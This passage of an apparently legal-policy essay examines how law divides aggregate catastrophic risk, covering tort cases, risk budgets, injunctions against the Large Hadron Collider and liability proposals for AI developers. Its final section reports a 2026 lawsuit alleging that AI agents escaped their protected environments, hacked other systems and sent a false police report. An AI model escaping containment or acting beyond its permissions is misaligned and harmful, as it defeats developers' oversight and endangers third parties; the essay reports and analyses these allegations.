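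Pardini and Anselmo thought their figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the true risk were twice as high, the chance that nobody had been hurt in the whole space age would be less than 5 percent. According to UBC News' *Space rocket junk could have deadly consequences unless governments act* (2022), the astronomer Aaron Boley knew of no reported casualties. The estimates are therefore probably not far too low, unless some injuries went unreported. Boley blamed the practice of assessing launches one at a time for making the risk seem negligible.

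The gap is even wider for the networks now under construction. A team led by Ewan Wright of the University of British Columbia studied eleven of them, with 73,369 satellites in all. According to the space journalist Leonard David, the team found a 40 percent chance of casualties on the ground if the satellites do not burn up entirely. The chance per satellite is about 1 in 140,000, far below the limit. The risks from different satellites may also not be independent, because engineers do not yet understand well how one common fuel tank material behaves during re-entry, and a mistake about it could affect every satellite that uses it.

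A 40 percent chance of at least one casualty amounts to about half an expected casualty. At $10 million per casualty, that is an expected loss of $5 million, or about $70 per satellite, so a valuable satellite is still worth launching after the risks are added up. The better objections concern who bears the risk and whether the satellites' benefits overlap. Scimex's *10% chance someone gets hit by falling rocket debris* describes a study of rocket stages that found people in the global south bear a disproportionate share of the danger. Wright's team pointed out that fewer satellites with more capacity and longer lives could replace some of those planned. The team wants regulators to assess each network as a whole, but eleven networks could each pass that assessment without anyone limiting their combined risk.

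## Dividing an aggregate risk among those who contribute to it

Even if a regulator knew the combined risk from all twenty laboratories, someone would still have to decide how much of that risk each may create and how much each should pay if harm occurs. Courts usually face this problem after an injury, when several people have been careless and nobody can tell which of them caused it.

### Hunters and drug companies

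In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men. When a bird rose between them, both men fired toward Summers from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury was the serious one, and it came from only one of the guns, but nobody could tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California reasoned that if Summers had to prove who had hit him, both men might escape liability although both had been careless. It held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not caused it.

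When wrongdoers are jointly and severally liable, as these hunters were, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, but only once. Whoever pays can then ask the others to contribute.

Each of the two hunters was equally likely to have fired the shot. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered an injury that any of about 200 companies might have caused. Judith Sindell developed a tumor because her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. By the time the tumor appeared, nobody could say which company had made the pills. Only five companies were before the court, and the pills may have been made by a company that wasn't among them.

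The court let her sue if she brought in the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. Suppose that DES injured 1,000 women equally badly and one company had sold a tenth of it. Nobody could identify the hundred or so women that company had injured, so it would pay a tenth of the damages to each of the thousand, which comes to about the same total as paying those hundred in full. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

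New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989) and made companies pay even if they could prove that the mother had not taken their pills. According to LegalFly's *Case Summary Hymowitz v Eli Lilly Co*, the court tied each company's liability to the risk it had created for the public. This comes close to making companies pay for risk itself, though only after somebody has been hurt.

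Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, because they used the same formula and relied on each other's tests. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, since manufacturers commonly imitate each other without agreeing to be careless. Twenty directors who relied on the same safety report could likewise argue that they never agreed to be careless. Their argument would be weaker if they had also left safety to a joint committee. In 1972, a federal court allowed a suit against six makers of blasting caps, nearly the whole American industry, partly because they had delegated some safety work to their trade association.

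### Asbestos

English courts developed a similar rule for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes decades after a worker breathes it in. Many victims had worked for several careless employers, and scientists could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords let these workers sue any employer who had materially increased their risk.

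Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. The family of one victim, Mr. Patterson, could therefore collect only about 17 percent of the compensation, because two bankrupt companies accounted for 83 percent of the time he had been exposed. Within three months, Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma. Under the Compensation Act 2006, every employer who materially increased the risk is liable for the whole amount.

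The increase does not have to be large. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a woman's workplace had added only 18 percent to the asbestos she would have breathed anyway. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, there was about a 15 percent chance that the workplace dust had caused her cancer. The employer argued that it should be liable only if it had at least doubled her exposure. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument, and the employer had to pay in full.

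The 2006 act does not cover lung cancer, which asbestos can also cause. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld an award that made each employer pay only for its share of the increased risk. An English employer may therefore owe full damages or only a small fraction of them for the same asbestos exposure, depending on which cancer the worker develops.

The practical difference between these rules is who bears the loss when a wrongdoer cannot pay. Suppose all twenty laboratories carelessly dump equal amounts of the same chemical, and people in a nearby town fall ill, with losses of $2 billion.

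| Rule | If all twenty can pay | If eight are bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Each is liable for everything | Victims collect $2 billion; each laboratory ends up paying $100 million | Victims collect $2 billion; the other twelve pay about $167 million each |
| Each is liable for its share | Victims collect $2 billion; each laboratory pays $100 million | Victims collect $1.2 billion; the other twelve pay $100 million each |

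Making each laboratory liable for everything is harsh on one that caused a twentieth of the danger, but it gives laboratories a reason to care how safe their competitors are. That makes it the better rule when the main concern is the total risk.

### Making near misses expensive

These rules all work only if there is a victim, a court and a defendant with money, and extinction would leave none of them. Even if a court survived and could take everything a $50 billion laboratory owned, a 1 in 100 million chance of that judgment would cost the laboratory only $500 in expectation. The expected loss to everyone else from its run is $800 million.

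To get around this, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gave the example of a system that might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone. That amounts to 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million per life. No company could compensate anyone for either disaster, so Weil would spread the cost over the accidents for which victims can still collect.

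One way to set the amount is to make the average payment equal the expected harm:

punitive damages = expected harm that nobody could compensate / probability of a smaller accident

For a laboratory run, the numerator is $800 million. If the run also has a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, the laboratory should pay $8 billion when that accident happens. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it should pay $800 billion, which is more than it has. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion. At that limit, the smaller accident would need a probability of at least 8 percent for the damages to cover the risk.

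The proposal therefore works best for disasters that come with plenty of warning. Weil accepts that liability will not deter a large disaster unless smaller, more likely incidents tend to accompany it. An AI system stealing money against its developer's wishes might plausibly be such an incident. It is hard to think of one in the collider cases, since a helium leak, for example, would reveal nothing about the risk from strangelets.

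Companies could also learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents while leaving the large risk as it was. Weil would make the damages depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent the small accident would also make the disaster less likely. That is the right remedy in principle, but juries would have to estimate this effect for disasters nobody has seen. Weil thinks juries can be quite inaccurate without undermining the incentives, as long as their estimates aren't systematically too high or too low. But jurors in the experiments punished companies more heavily for placing a higher value on life, which is a reason to doubt that juries would meet this condition.

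American law would have to change too. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a victim would have to show that the developer was reckless, which is difficult to determine when the harm is enormous but its probability is tiny. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages may exceed ordinary damages. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, recommends making punitive damages easier to obtain and no longer requiring proof of negligence.

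### Budgets for risk

Under a risk budget, someone fixes the total permitted probability of harm before any accident happens and divides it among the people or components that might cause the harm.

Space agencies tried dividing an aggregate risk in the 1960s. Scientists feared that spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars and spoil the search for life there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, decided that the chance of contaminating the planet during the whole period of exploration should be at most 1 in 1,000. It allotted 4.4 in 10,000 to the United States, the same to the Soviet Union, and 1.2 in 10,000 to all other countries together. Each country could then divide its share among its missions. If the Americans had planned 22 equally risky missions, each could have had a 1 in 50,000 chance of contaminating Mars.

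To use the budget, engineers had to estimate the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars, and experts' estimates of that chance varied enormously. In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced the calculation for Mars with standard cleaning requirements for different kinds of mission. It later limited each mission's chance of contaminating the ocean on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, to 1 in 10,000, so ten missions at the limit would have a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

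Aviation's limit of 1 in 1 billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure also comes from dividing a total allowed risk, here among an assumed hundred possible failures. An airplane with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would therefore have three times the intended risk.

### Who gets the shares

Suppose a regulator allows the twenty laboratories a total risk of 1 in 10 million a year, enough for ten ordinary runs. An equal share is 1 in 200 million, half the risk of one run. Suppose too that the runs differ in value, with ten worth $15 billion each and ten worth $5 billion each. The regulator could give every laboratory the same share, give larger shares to those with more valuable runs, or start with equal shares and let the laboratories trade them. The result also depends on whether laboratories can buy the $50 million shield that halves the risk of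 a run.

| Rule | Without shields | With shields |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no trading | No runs | All twenty runs, worth $199 billion after paying for shields |
| Shares in proportion to benefit, no trading | No runs | The ten valuable runs, worth $149.5 billion |
| Equal shares with trading | The ten valuable runs, worth $150 billion | All twenty runs, worth $199 billion |

Dividing the risk in proportion to benefit works poorly here. A laboratory whose run is worth $15 billion is allowed a risk of 1 in 133 million, which is too little for an unshielded run and more than it needs for a shielded one. A laboratory whose run is worth $5 billion is allowed 1 in 400 million, which is too little to use. Directors can also get a larger share by exaggerating what their research is worth.

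Trading avoids both problems, because a laboratory has to pay for any extra risk it wants to create. Extinction risk is unusually well suited to trading in one respect, because every run endangers the same people. Tradable permits for ordinary pollution, by contrast, can leave one neighborhood with most of the smoke.

The main weakness is that nobody can measure a 1 in 200 million chance the way an inspector can meter a chimney's emissions. A laboratory could get more use out of its permit by commissioning a more optimistic safety report. At the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000, a single run would use about ten times the entire budget.

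Adding up the risks of individual runs can also overstate their combined risk. If all the danger comes from one unknown law of nature that any run would test, twenty runs together carry the same risk as one run, 1 in 100 million, which is a tenth of the budget. Equal shares without trading or shields would still forbid every run. A regulator should therefore use the budget to limit the combined risk, and treat individual shares as a convenience that works when the runs are independent.

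A budget also doesn't determine who deserves the shares. COSPAR's division suited the two countries that were already sending spacecraft to Mars. A poor country whose people would die in a laboratory accident might reasonably ask why the twenty laboratories should get valuable permits for free. The regulator could instead auction the permits and spend the money on the people at risk, though this would not replace their consent.

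### Small shares of climate change

Courts have recently had to deal with an existing budget of this kind, the limited amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping global warming below a given temperature. Almost every country or company can say that its own emissions are too small to matter.

The Dutch government argued along these lines when the environmental group Urgenda sued it for doing too little to cut emissions. In December 2019 the Supreme Court ordered the government to cut them by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Netherlands produced less than 1 percent of the world's emissions, but the judges held that it had to do its part because every reduction leaves more room in the remaining carbon budget. They took the 25 percent from targets for developed countries that scientists and governments had widely accepted, whereas nobody has agreed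 on a comparable target for extinction risk.

A German case involved similar reasoning about a company. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. He sued RWE, a German energy company that, by the estimate he relied on, had produced about 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He originally asked it to pay roughly €17,000, the same percentage of the cost of protecting the city.

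In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay its share, even when its emissions were a small part of the total and the damage was on another continent. Lliuya still lost, because the court found only about a 1 percent chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years and thought the water would be too shallow and slow to endanger the building.

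Each of twenty laboratories would contribute 5 percent of their combined risk, more than ten times RWE's share of emissions, so a director could hardly call the contribution negligible. But all twenty runs together have a risk of 1 in 5 million, far below the flood risk of about 1 in 3,000 a year that the court found insufficient. The comparison is not decisive, because the court was considering minor flooding in one house rather than the deaths of everyone.

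In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on what countries owe each other over climate change. It said that many countries' acts can together create a risk of significant harm even when each country's share is hard to identify. It also said that a country injured by climate change may hold each country that broke its obligations separately responsible, but must show a sufficiently direct connection between the breach and its injury. In judging whether a risk is significant, the court considered probability and severity together, much as the *Hall* court did.

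The opinion is not binding and applies to countries rather than companies, but governments must take care over what companies do on their territory. A country that hosted five of the laboratories could not easily excuse itself by pointing to the fifteen elsewhere.

### Street races

A criminal court cannot convict someone of a twentieth of a manslaughter, and a 5 percent chance that a defendant caused a death falls far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors therefore need a reason to treat several people's risky conduct as one joint act. The usual example is a street race.

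Civil courts have long made both drivers in a street race pay when one of them hits a bystander, and the Supreme Court of California cited such a case in its decision about the quail hunters. Criminal courts have disagreed. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), a driver died when he swerved into the path of an oncoming truck while trying to overtake his opponent. Pennsylvania's highest court reversed the surviving driver's conviction for involuntary manslaughter because the dead man had brought about his own death by choosing to swerve.

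The Iowa Supreme Court took the other view in *State v. McFadden* (1982). One of two racing drivers lost control and hit an oncoming car, killing himself and a six-year-old girl. The court upheld the other racer's involuntary manslaughter convictions for both deaths, although his car had touched nobody. It declined to require a closer causal connection than civil law does. This decision is more persuasive, at least for the girl's death, because a race takes two drivers and each gives the other a reason to go faster.

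The outcome of the twenty directors' case could depend on whether they are like racing drivers. Under the slower version of the sliding scale, the risk from each run is within the limit, but the combined risk from all twenty exceeds it. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that each director is responsible for the combined risk.

That would be reasonable if the directors had agreed to make their runs together, since each would have encouraged the others. It would be much harder to justify if they were only competitors. Racing drivers can see each other and respond within seconds, whereas a director may barely know what the other laboratories are planning. Even a director who knew all their plans would, on the reasoning in *Sindell*, be imitating the others rather than conspiring with them. The case for joint recklessness among competitors is strongest when they are openly racing for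 the same prize and each director knows that speeding up will make the rest cut corners.

### Proposals for AI developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a model law for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The act would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, so they would have to pay however careful they had been. Catastrophes include events that cause at least 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

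The bill would apply joint and several liability to every such developer in a model's "chain of development". If one company trained a model and another made it more capable, victims could collect full damages from either. The company that paid could recover part from the other, according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Businesses that only used or resold the model would owe nothing under the bill, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost onto them.

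This divides responsibility among companies that worked on the same model, not among rivals whose separate models add to the same danger. The bill counts only the deaths that a single developer's models cause over twelve months. If twenty developers each caused 90 deaths in separate accidents, none would reach the threshold of 100, although 1,800 people would have died. Victims could still sue under other laws.

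Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed copying the liability rules for nuclear power instead. Developers would again be strictly liable, but only they could be sued, their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. The cap and the exclusion of other defendants keep premiums affordable. Trout doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

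Unlike a lawsuit, compulsory insurance makes companies pay in advance for the danger they create, even if they underestimate it. Trout thought that the companies that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to win the race. He also expected insurers to pool their money, because no single insurer could cover such losses. A pool that insured every developer would have a financial reason to add up all their risks, which most regulators of rockets and satellites have not done. Nuclear insurers already inspect the plants they cover. When a power company ignored its warnings, an industry body that shares safety practices once took them to the company's board and helped to force out the chief executive.

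But Trout's plan covers disasters that insurers can pay for, and at $10 million per life, $200 billion covers about 20,000 deaths. Once a disaster reaches the policy limit, the insurer loses no more even if everyone dies, so it has no financial reason to worry about the additional deaths.

The larger dispute is over how much to rely on lawsuits. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave lawsuits a useful but secondary role beside regulation, partly because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answered that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers do not bear the harm they risk for others. Liability also does not require officials to know how to make AI safe. This is an advantage while nobody knows how, but it depends on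 plaintiffs being able to collect damages.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argued that strict liability can fail even in a disaster that people survive. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and the company would then owe nothing. This is a serious objection to the model bill, though the bill also leaves negligence claims available.

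Weil has replied that negligence law concerns only precautions and does not cover a decision to build something that no precaution would make safe. Ramakrishnan disagreed and quoted Lord Reid's opinion in *Bolton v Stone* that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan is right that courts can condemn an activity as well as the way someone carries it out, but Lord Reid's remark applies only when the risk is substantial.

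Ramakrishnan also found ways that liability makes things worse. A company that studies its model's dangers creates evidence for people who might sue it. Publishing a model for anyone to download is often the riskier choice, but the company then keeps no record of who uses it, so victims of an attack may never prove which model was involved. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it may try something even more dangerous in the hope of earning enough to survive.

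In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on ordinary liability law instead. Two years later he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and called reliance on liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse. He suggested that legislatures could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent experts to look for the danger. But a director has even less money than a company, and could pay nothing after an extinction. He concluded that officials or independent experts need the legal power to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

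## Asking a court to stop a risk before any harm occurs

If no official has the power to check dangerous work in advance, people who fear an experiment can ask a court to stop it. For most dangers, a court can instead wait until after an accident, when it knows what went wrong. No court would exist after human extinction, so judges can only consider that risk in advance.

Opponents of a risky project have three main legal options. They can seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In some countries they can bring a constitutional complaint, arguing that the government has failed in its duty to protect their lives. They can also try to persuade a prosecutor to charge someone with reckless endangerment, a crime that requires no injury.

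### Why courts rarely forbid a mere risk

American courts seldom forbid something just because it might cause harm. There are a few exceptions, such as protective orders against violent partners, which courts routinely issue even if nobody has been hurt yet. The law professor Eric Johnson, who wrote *The Black Hole Case* about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), explained that judges are better at settling doubts about the law than doubts about the future. If homeowners sue to stop an airport from opening at night, everyone knows the planes will be noisy, and the court only has to decide whether the homeowners have a right to quiet. If they sue because a plane might crash, nobody knows whether anyone will ever be hurt. Such suits are also seldom necessary, since someone whose drunken neighbor fires guns in the front yard, for example, can call the police.

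The most helpful precedent for plaintiffs is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A coal company in eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and a railroad feared this would cause landslides on its track. The trial judge thought a landslide might well happen, but was unlikely to come down as a train was passing. He refused an injunction because it would cost the coal company far more than it would benefit the railroad. The Sixth Circuit reversed, declaring that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

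Taken literally, that sentence would require closing the railroad too, since every train puts somebody at slight risk. Johnson thought the reasoning applied well to the collider. But the railroad had described a familiar danger, and even the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable. The case is therefore good authority for stopping a known hazard that will probably kill nobody, but much weaker for stopping a 1 in 100 million risk.

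### The sliding scale for injunctions

A trial can take years, so plaintiffs often ask first for a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity until the trial is over. The judge considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win and how much each side would suffer in the meantime. Many courts use a sliding scale, under which plaintiffs who face greater hardship can show a lower likelihood of success. In one version, the plaintiffs need only raise "serious questions" if the balance of hardships tips "sharply" in their favor.

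The probability on this scale is the chance of winning the case, not the chance of the harm. Posner, sitting as a judge in 1986, wrote the scale as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiffs will win at trial, Hp is the harm to them if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Suppose that waiting for a trial would cost one of the twenty laboratories $1 billion. The table shows the minimum P the plaintiffs would need for an injunction if the court values the life of each person now alive at $10 million.

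| How the court counts the harm from a run | Harm without an injunction | Required chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| In full, however unlikely it is | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80 million |
| Multiplied by the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000 | $81 billion | about 1.2 percent |
| Multiplied by a risk of 1 in 100 million | $800 million | about 56 percent |

Multiplying the harm by its probability is more sensible than counting it in full, which would lead a court to stop almost any experiment that someone had called world-ending. But the judge then needs a figure for the risk, and the two sides disagree about that figure. Johnson thought the harm would be so great that it would outweigh even an enormous discount for improbability. On these figures, he is right if the court uses the corrected risk but not if it uses the original one.

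In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court made the sliding scale less useful against unlikely harms. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off Southern California because it might injure marine mammals. The lower courts had held that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required them to show that such harm was likely. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether plaintiffs who meet that requirement can still get an injunction by raising only "serious questions" about the merits, without showing that they are likely to win.

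A federal court grants a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiffs are likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. Extinction is irreparable, but a 1 in 100 million chance doesn't make it likely, so a laboratory could defeat the request without discussing how many people might die. The plaintiffs could reply that exposure to the risk is itself an injury, and that this injury is certain. A court that accepted this argument would have to hear complaints about every small danger.

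### Where the usual tests break down

Johnson thought three of the methods judges normally use would fail in a suit against the LHC, starting with the balance of hardships. An injunction would delay one of the most expensive experiments in history and leave thousands of people idle, but without one the world might end. The hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiffs, so the injunction depends on whether they have raised a serious question, and a judge has no way to tell. CERN's main argument about black holes came from a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, and even John Ellis of CERN seemed to think that physicists trained in other fields might not be able to follow it.

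The judge would then turn to experts. Under *Daubert* (1993), federal judges screen scientific testimony by asking, among other things, whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it. Johnson found these questions useless for the collider. The direct way to test its safety is to switch it on, and years of safe operation would not prove that the next collision was safe. The critics' papers had received a kind of review, because physicists had discussed them at length online. The physicists whose acceptance would count were the people accused of misjudging the risk.

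This overstates the difficulty. Physicists can test parts of a safety argument without running the collider, by studying stars that have survived similar collisions. The online discussion doesn't help the critics much if it exposed mistakes in their papers. The point about general acceptance is stronger, since physicists who spoke out might damage their careers. But the critics' case also depends on modern physics, so a judge who distrusted the whole field would have no reason to believe the danger was real.

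Cost-benefit analysis was the third method to fail. If losing the Earth is an infinite loss, even a 1 in 1 trillion risk of it has an infinite cost, although a physicist might describe both that risk and a risk of zero as no significant risk. With finite values, Johnson could get almost any answer he wanted. He turned Posner's net loss of $100 million for the collider on Long Island into a gain of $1.1 billion by raising the assumed research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year and valuing a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000. When he counted every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the cost of extinction rose to nearly $4 septillion. He also pointed out that American common law awards no damages for death itself, which might put the cost of a quick extinction at zero.

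That last suggestion is wrong because the amount a court awards for a death is not the value of a life. The other calculations show that arithmetic cannot settle a close case, but some conclusions hold even when the numbers change greatly. A $1,000 switch that prevents 80 expected deaths is worth buying whether a life is valued at $50,000 or $10 million.

### Judging how the scientists judged the risk

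Since a judge cannot check the physics, Johnson proposed checking how the physicists reached their conclusions. A court could ask how new the underlying theory was, how easily the physicists could have made ordinary mistakes, whether group pressure had discouraged doubts, and whether the people who assessed the risk had a stake in the answer. Courts are used to such questions, and they can make people hand over documents and testify under oath.

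If a court had asked CERN how it knew the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was safe, some of the answers would have been awkward. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might. In 2003 CERN relied on the prediction that any such black hole would evaporate, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that prediction questioned it. The 2008 argument relied instead on the survival of eight white dwarf stars, which seemed to rule out dangerous black holes, but the observations of five of those stars came from a single paper.

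Every major safety paper on the two colliders also had an author with ties to the laboratories involved. Johnson thought it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on such a panel. In a talk at CERN, Ellis asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson saw this as evidence of group pressure, but the joke is weak evidence for that.

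Johnson did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous or that a court should stop it. Evidence of this kind is a reason to trust a safety estimate less, but a judge cannot use it to estimate how large the risk would be if the safety estimate were wrong. Most pioneering research also involves new theory and scientists who want to go ahead, so a judge who stopped experiments on those grounds alone would stop many of them. The method is better suited to a milder order. For example, if all twenty laboratories relied on one report by their own employees, a judge could delay the runs until independent scientists had checked it.

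### The suits against the collider

No court got far enough to try this. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued the U.S. Department of Energy in Hawaii, arguing that American funding for the collider obliged the government to prepare an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the government's part in the project was too small for the environmental statute to apply. She suggested that the dispute belonged in politics. Had the opponents won, they would have gained only a pause while officials wrote the statement. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue.

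CERN was hard to sue because treaties protect it from the courts of Switzerland and France, where the collider is. So a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from the collider, sued her own government. Germany is a member of CERN, and she wanted it to press for the collider's energy to be limited to a level that older machines had already reached. She argued that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left. After losing in the administrative courts, she complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the government was failing to protect her life.

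In BVerfG (2010), the Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint, although it stated the sliding scale more strongly than any American court has. It held that the greater the danger to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. It also required that current science practically rule out any disaster of apocalyptic proportions that might follow from a research project. If experts cannot entirely exclude a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen, the state must take precautions, or end its own participation if it is taking part in the project.

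The court made an exception for what it called residual risk, so its standard does not forbid every chance of extinction. Nobody can exclude every imaginable harm, and citizens have to live with uncertainties that lie beyond present knowledge. To show more than a residual risk, the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the collider could destroy the Earth. She had relied partly on a general distrust of physical theory, and also on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out.

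The size of the possible harm did not reduce that burden. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) reasoned that the severity of a possible harm obliges the state to act only when someone has given a substantiated warning. It contrasted her complaint with earlier cases about nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and disagreed only about whether engineers could control it. The court left the scientific assessment to the government, since judges cannot settle a scientific controversy.

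### A floor on explanation

The German court required a lower probability as the potential harm grew, but its minimum standard of explanation stayed the same. Under that standard, a court can disregard a danger if nobody can explain how it would come about, whatever probability they give it. This differs from setting a minimum probability, which would allow any risk less likely than that minimum. The table compares the two approaches, using a minimum probability of 1 in 1 million.

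| Claimed danger | Floor on probability | Floor on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories' accident, which a safety report describes, at 1 in 100 million | ignored | considered |
| A critic's sincere estimate of 1 in 10, with no account of how the disaster would happen | considered, if the court accepts the figure | ignored |
| A stranger's threat that a demon will kill everyone | ignored | ignored |

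A director cannot bring an experiment below a minimum standard for explaining the risk by splitting it into twenty sessions, because the same explanation covers every session. The requirement also addresses one of the court's main concerns by protecting research from people who invent a new catastrophe for every project.

Its weakness is that some real dangers can't be explained until after they cause harm. Someone who warned before the Castle Bravo test that the calculation of the bomb's power might be wrong, without explaining how, would have been right but would have lost in court. Most of the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000 comes from the chance of an unidentified mistake, which the German court would probably treat as residual risk. Evidence of groupthink or bias would not be enough for the court either, because it does not explain how a black hole would swallow the Earth.

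The twenty laboratories would still be in a worse position than CERN, because their own report describes the accident. A German court would have to decide whether a 1 in 100 million chance is small enough for the accident to be practically ruled out, and the decision sets no numerical threshold for that.

### The 2026 suit against AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently directing research into such systems.

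The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI at least as capable as humans, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case.

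Unlike the collider's opponents, these plaintiffs can point to harm that has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. The complaint also describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

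It then quotes the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident.

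Such statements could help prove awareness in a criminal case, but an unfair competition claim does not require proof of awareness. Here they mainly make it awkward for the companies to call the danger speculative. They are poor evidence of how large the danger is, because Altman's remark sounds at least partly like a joke, and Amodei's figure is not an estimate of extinction and concerns AI in general rather than Anthropic's next model.

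The hacking incidents would better satisfy a court that wanted an explanation, because they show AI systems acting outside their developers' control. But a hacked library is several steps away from human extinction, and the incidents support a much narrower order than the one the plaintiffs want. Hacking is already illegal, so a judge could require better containment without deciding whether developing superhuman AI is unlawful. No statute plainly forbids developing it, and the collider's opponents had the same difficulty. Johnson observed that an injunction would have been easy to get if the LHC had violated a binding safety standard, but there was none.

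If the nonprofits ask for a preliminary injunction, California's courts will apply their own sliding scale rather than *Winter*. The greater the harm, the lower the likelihood of success that plaintiffs must show, but they must have some possibility of winning however great the harm. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by November 13.

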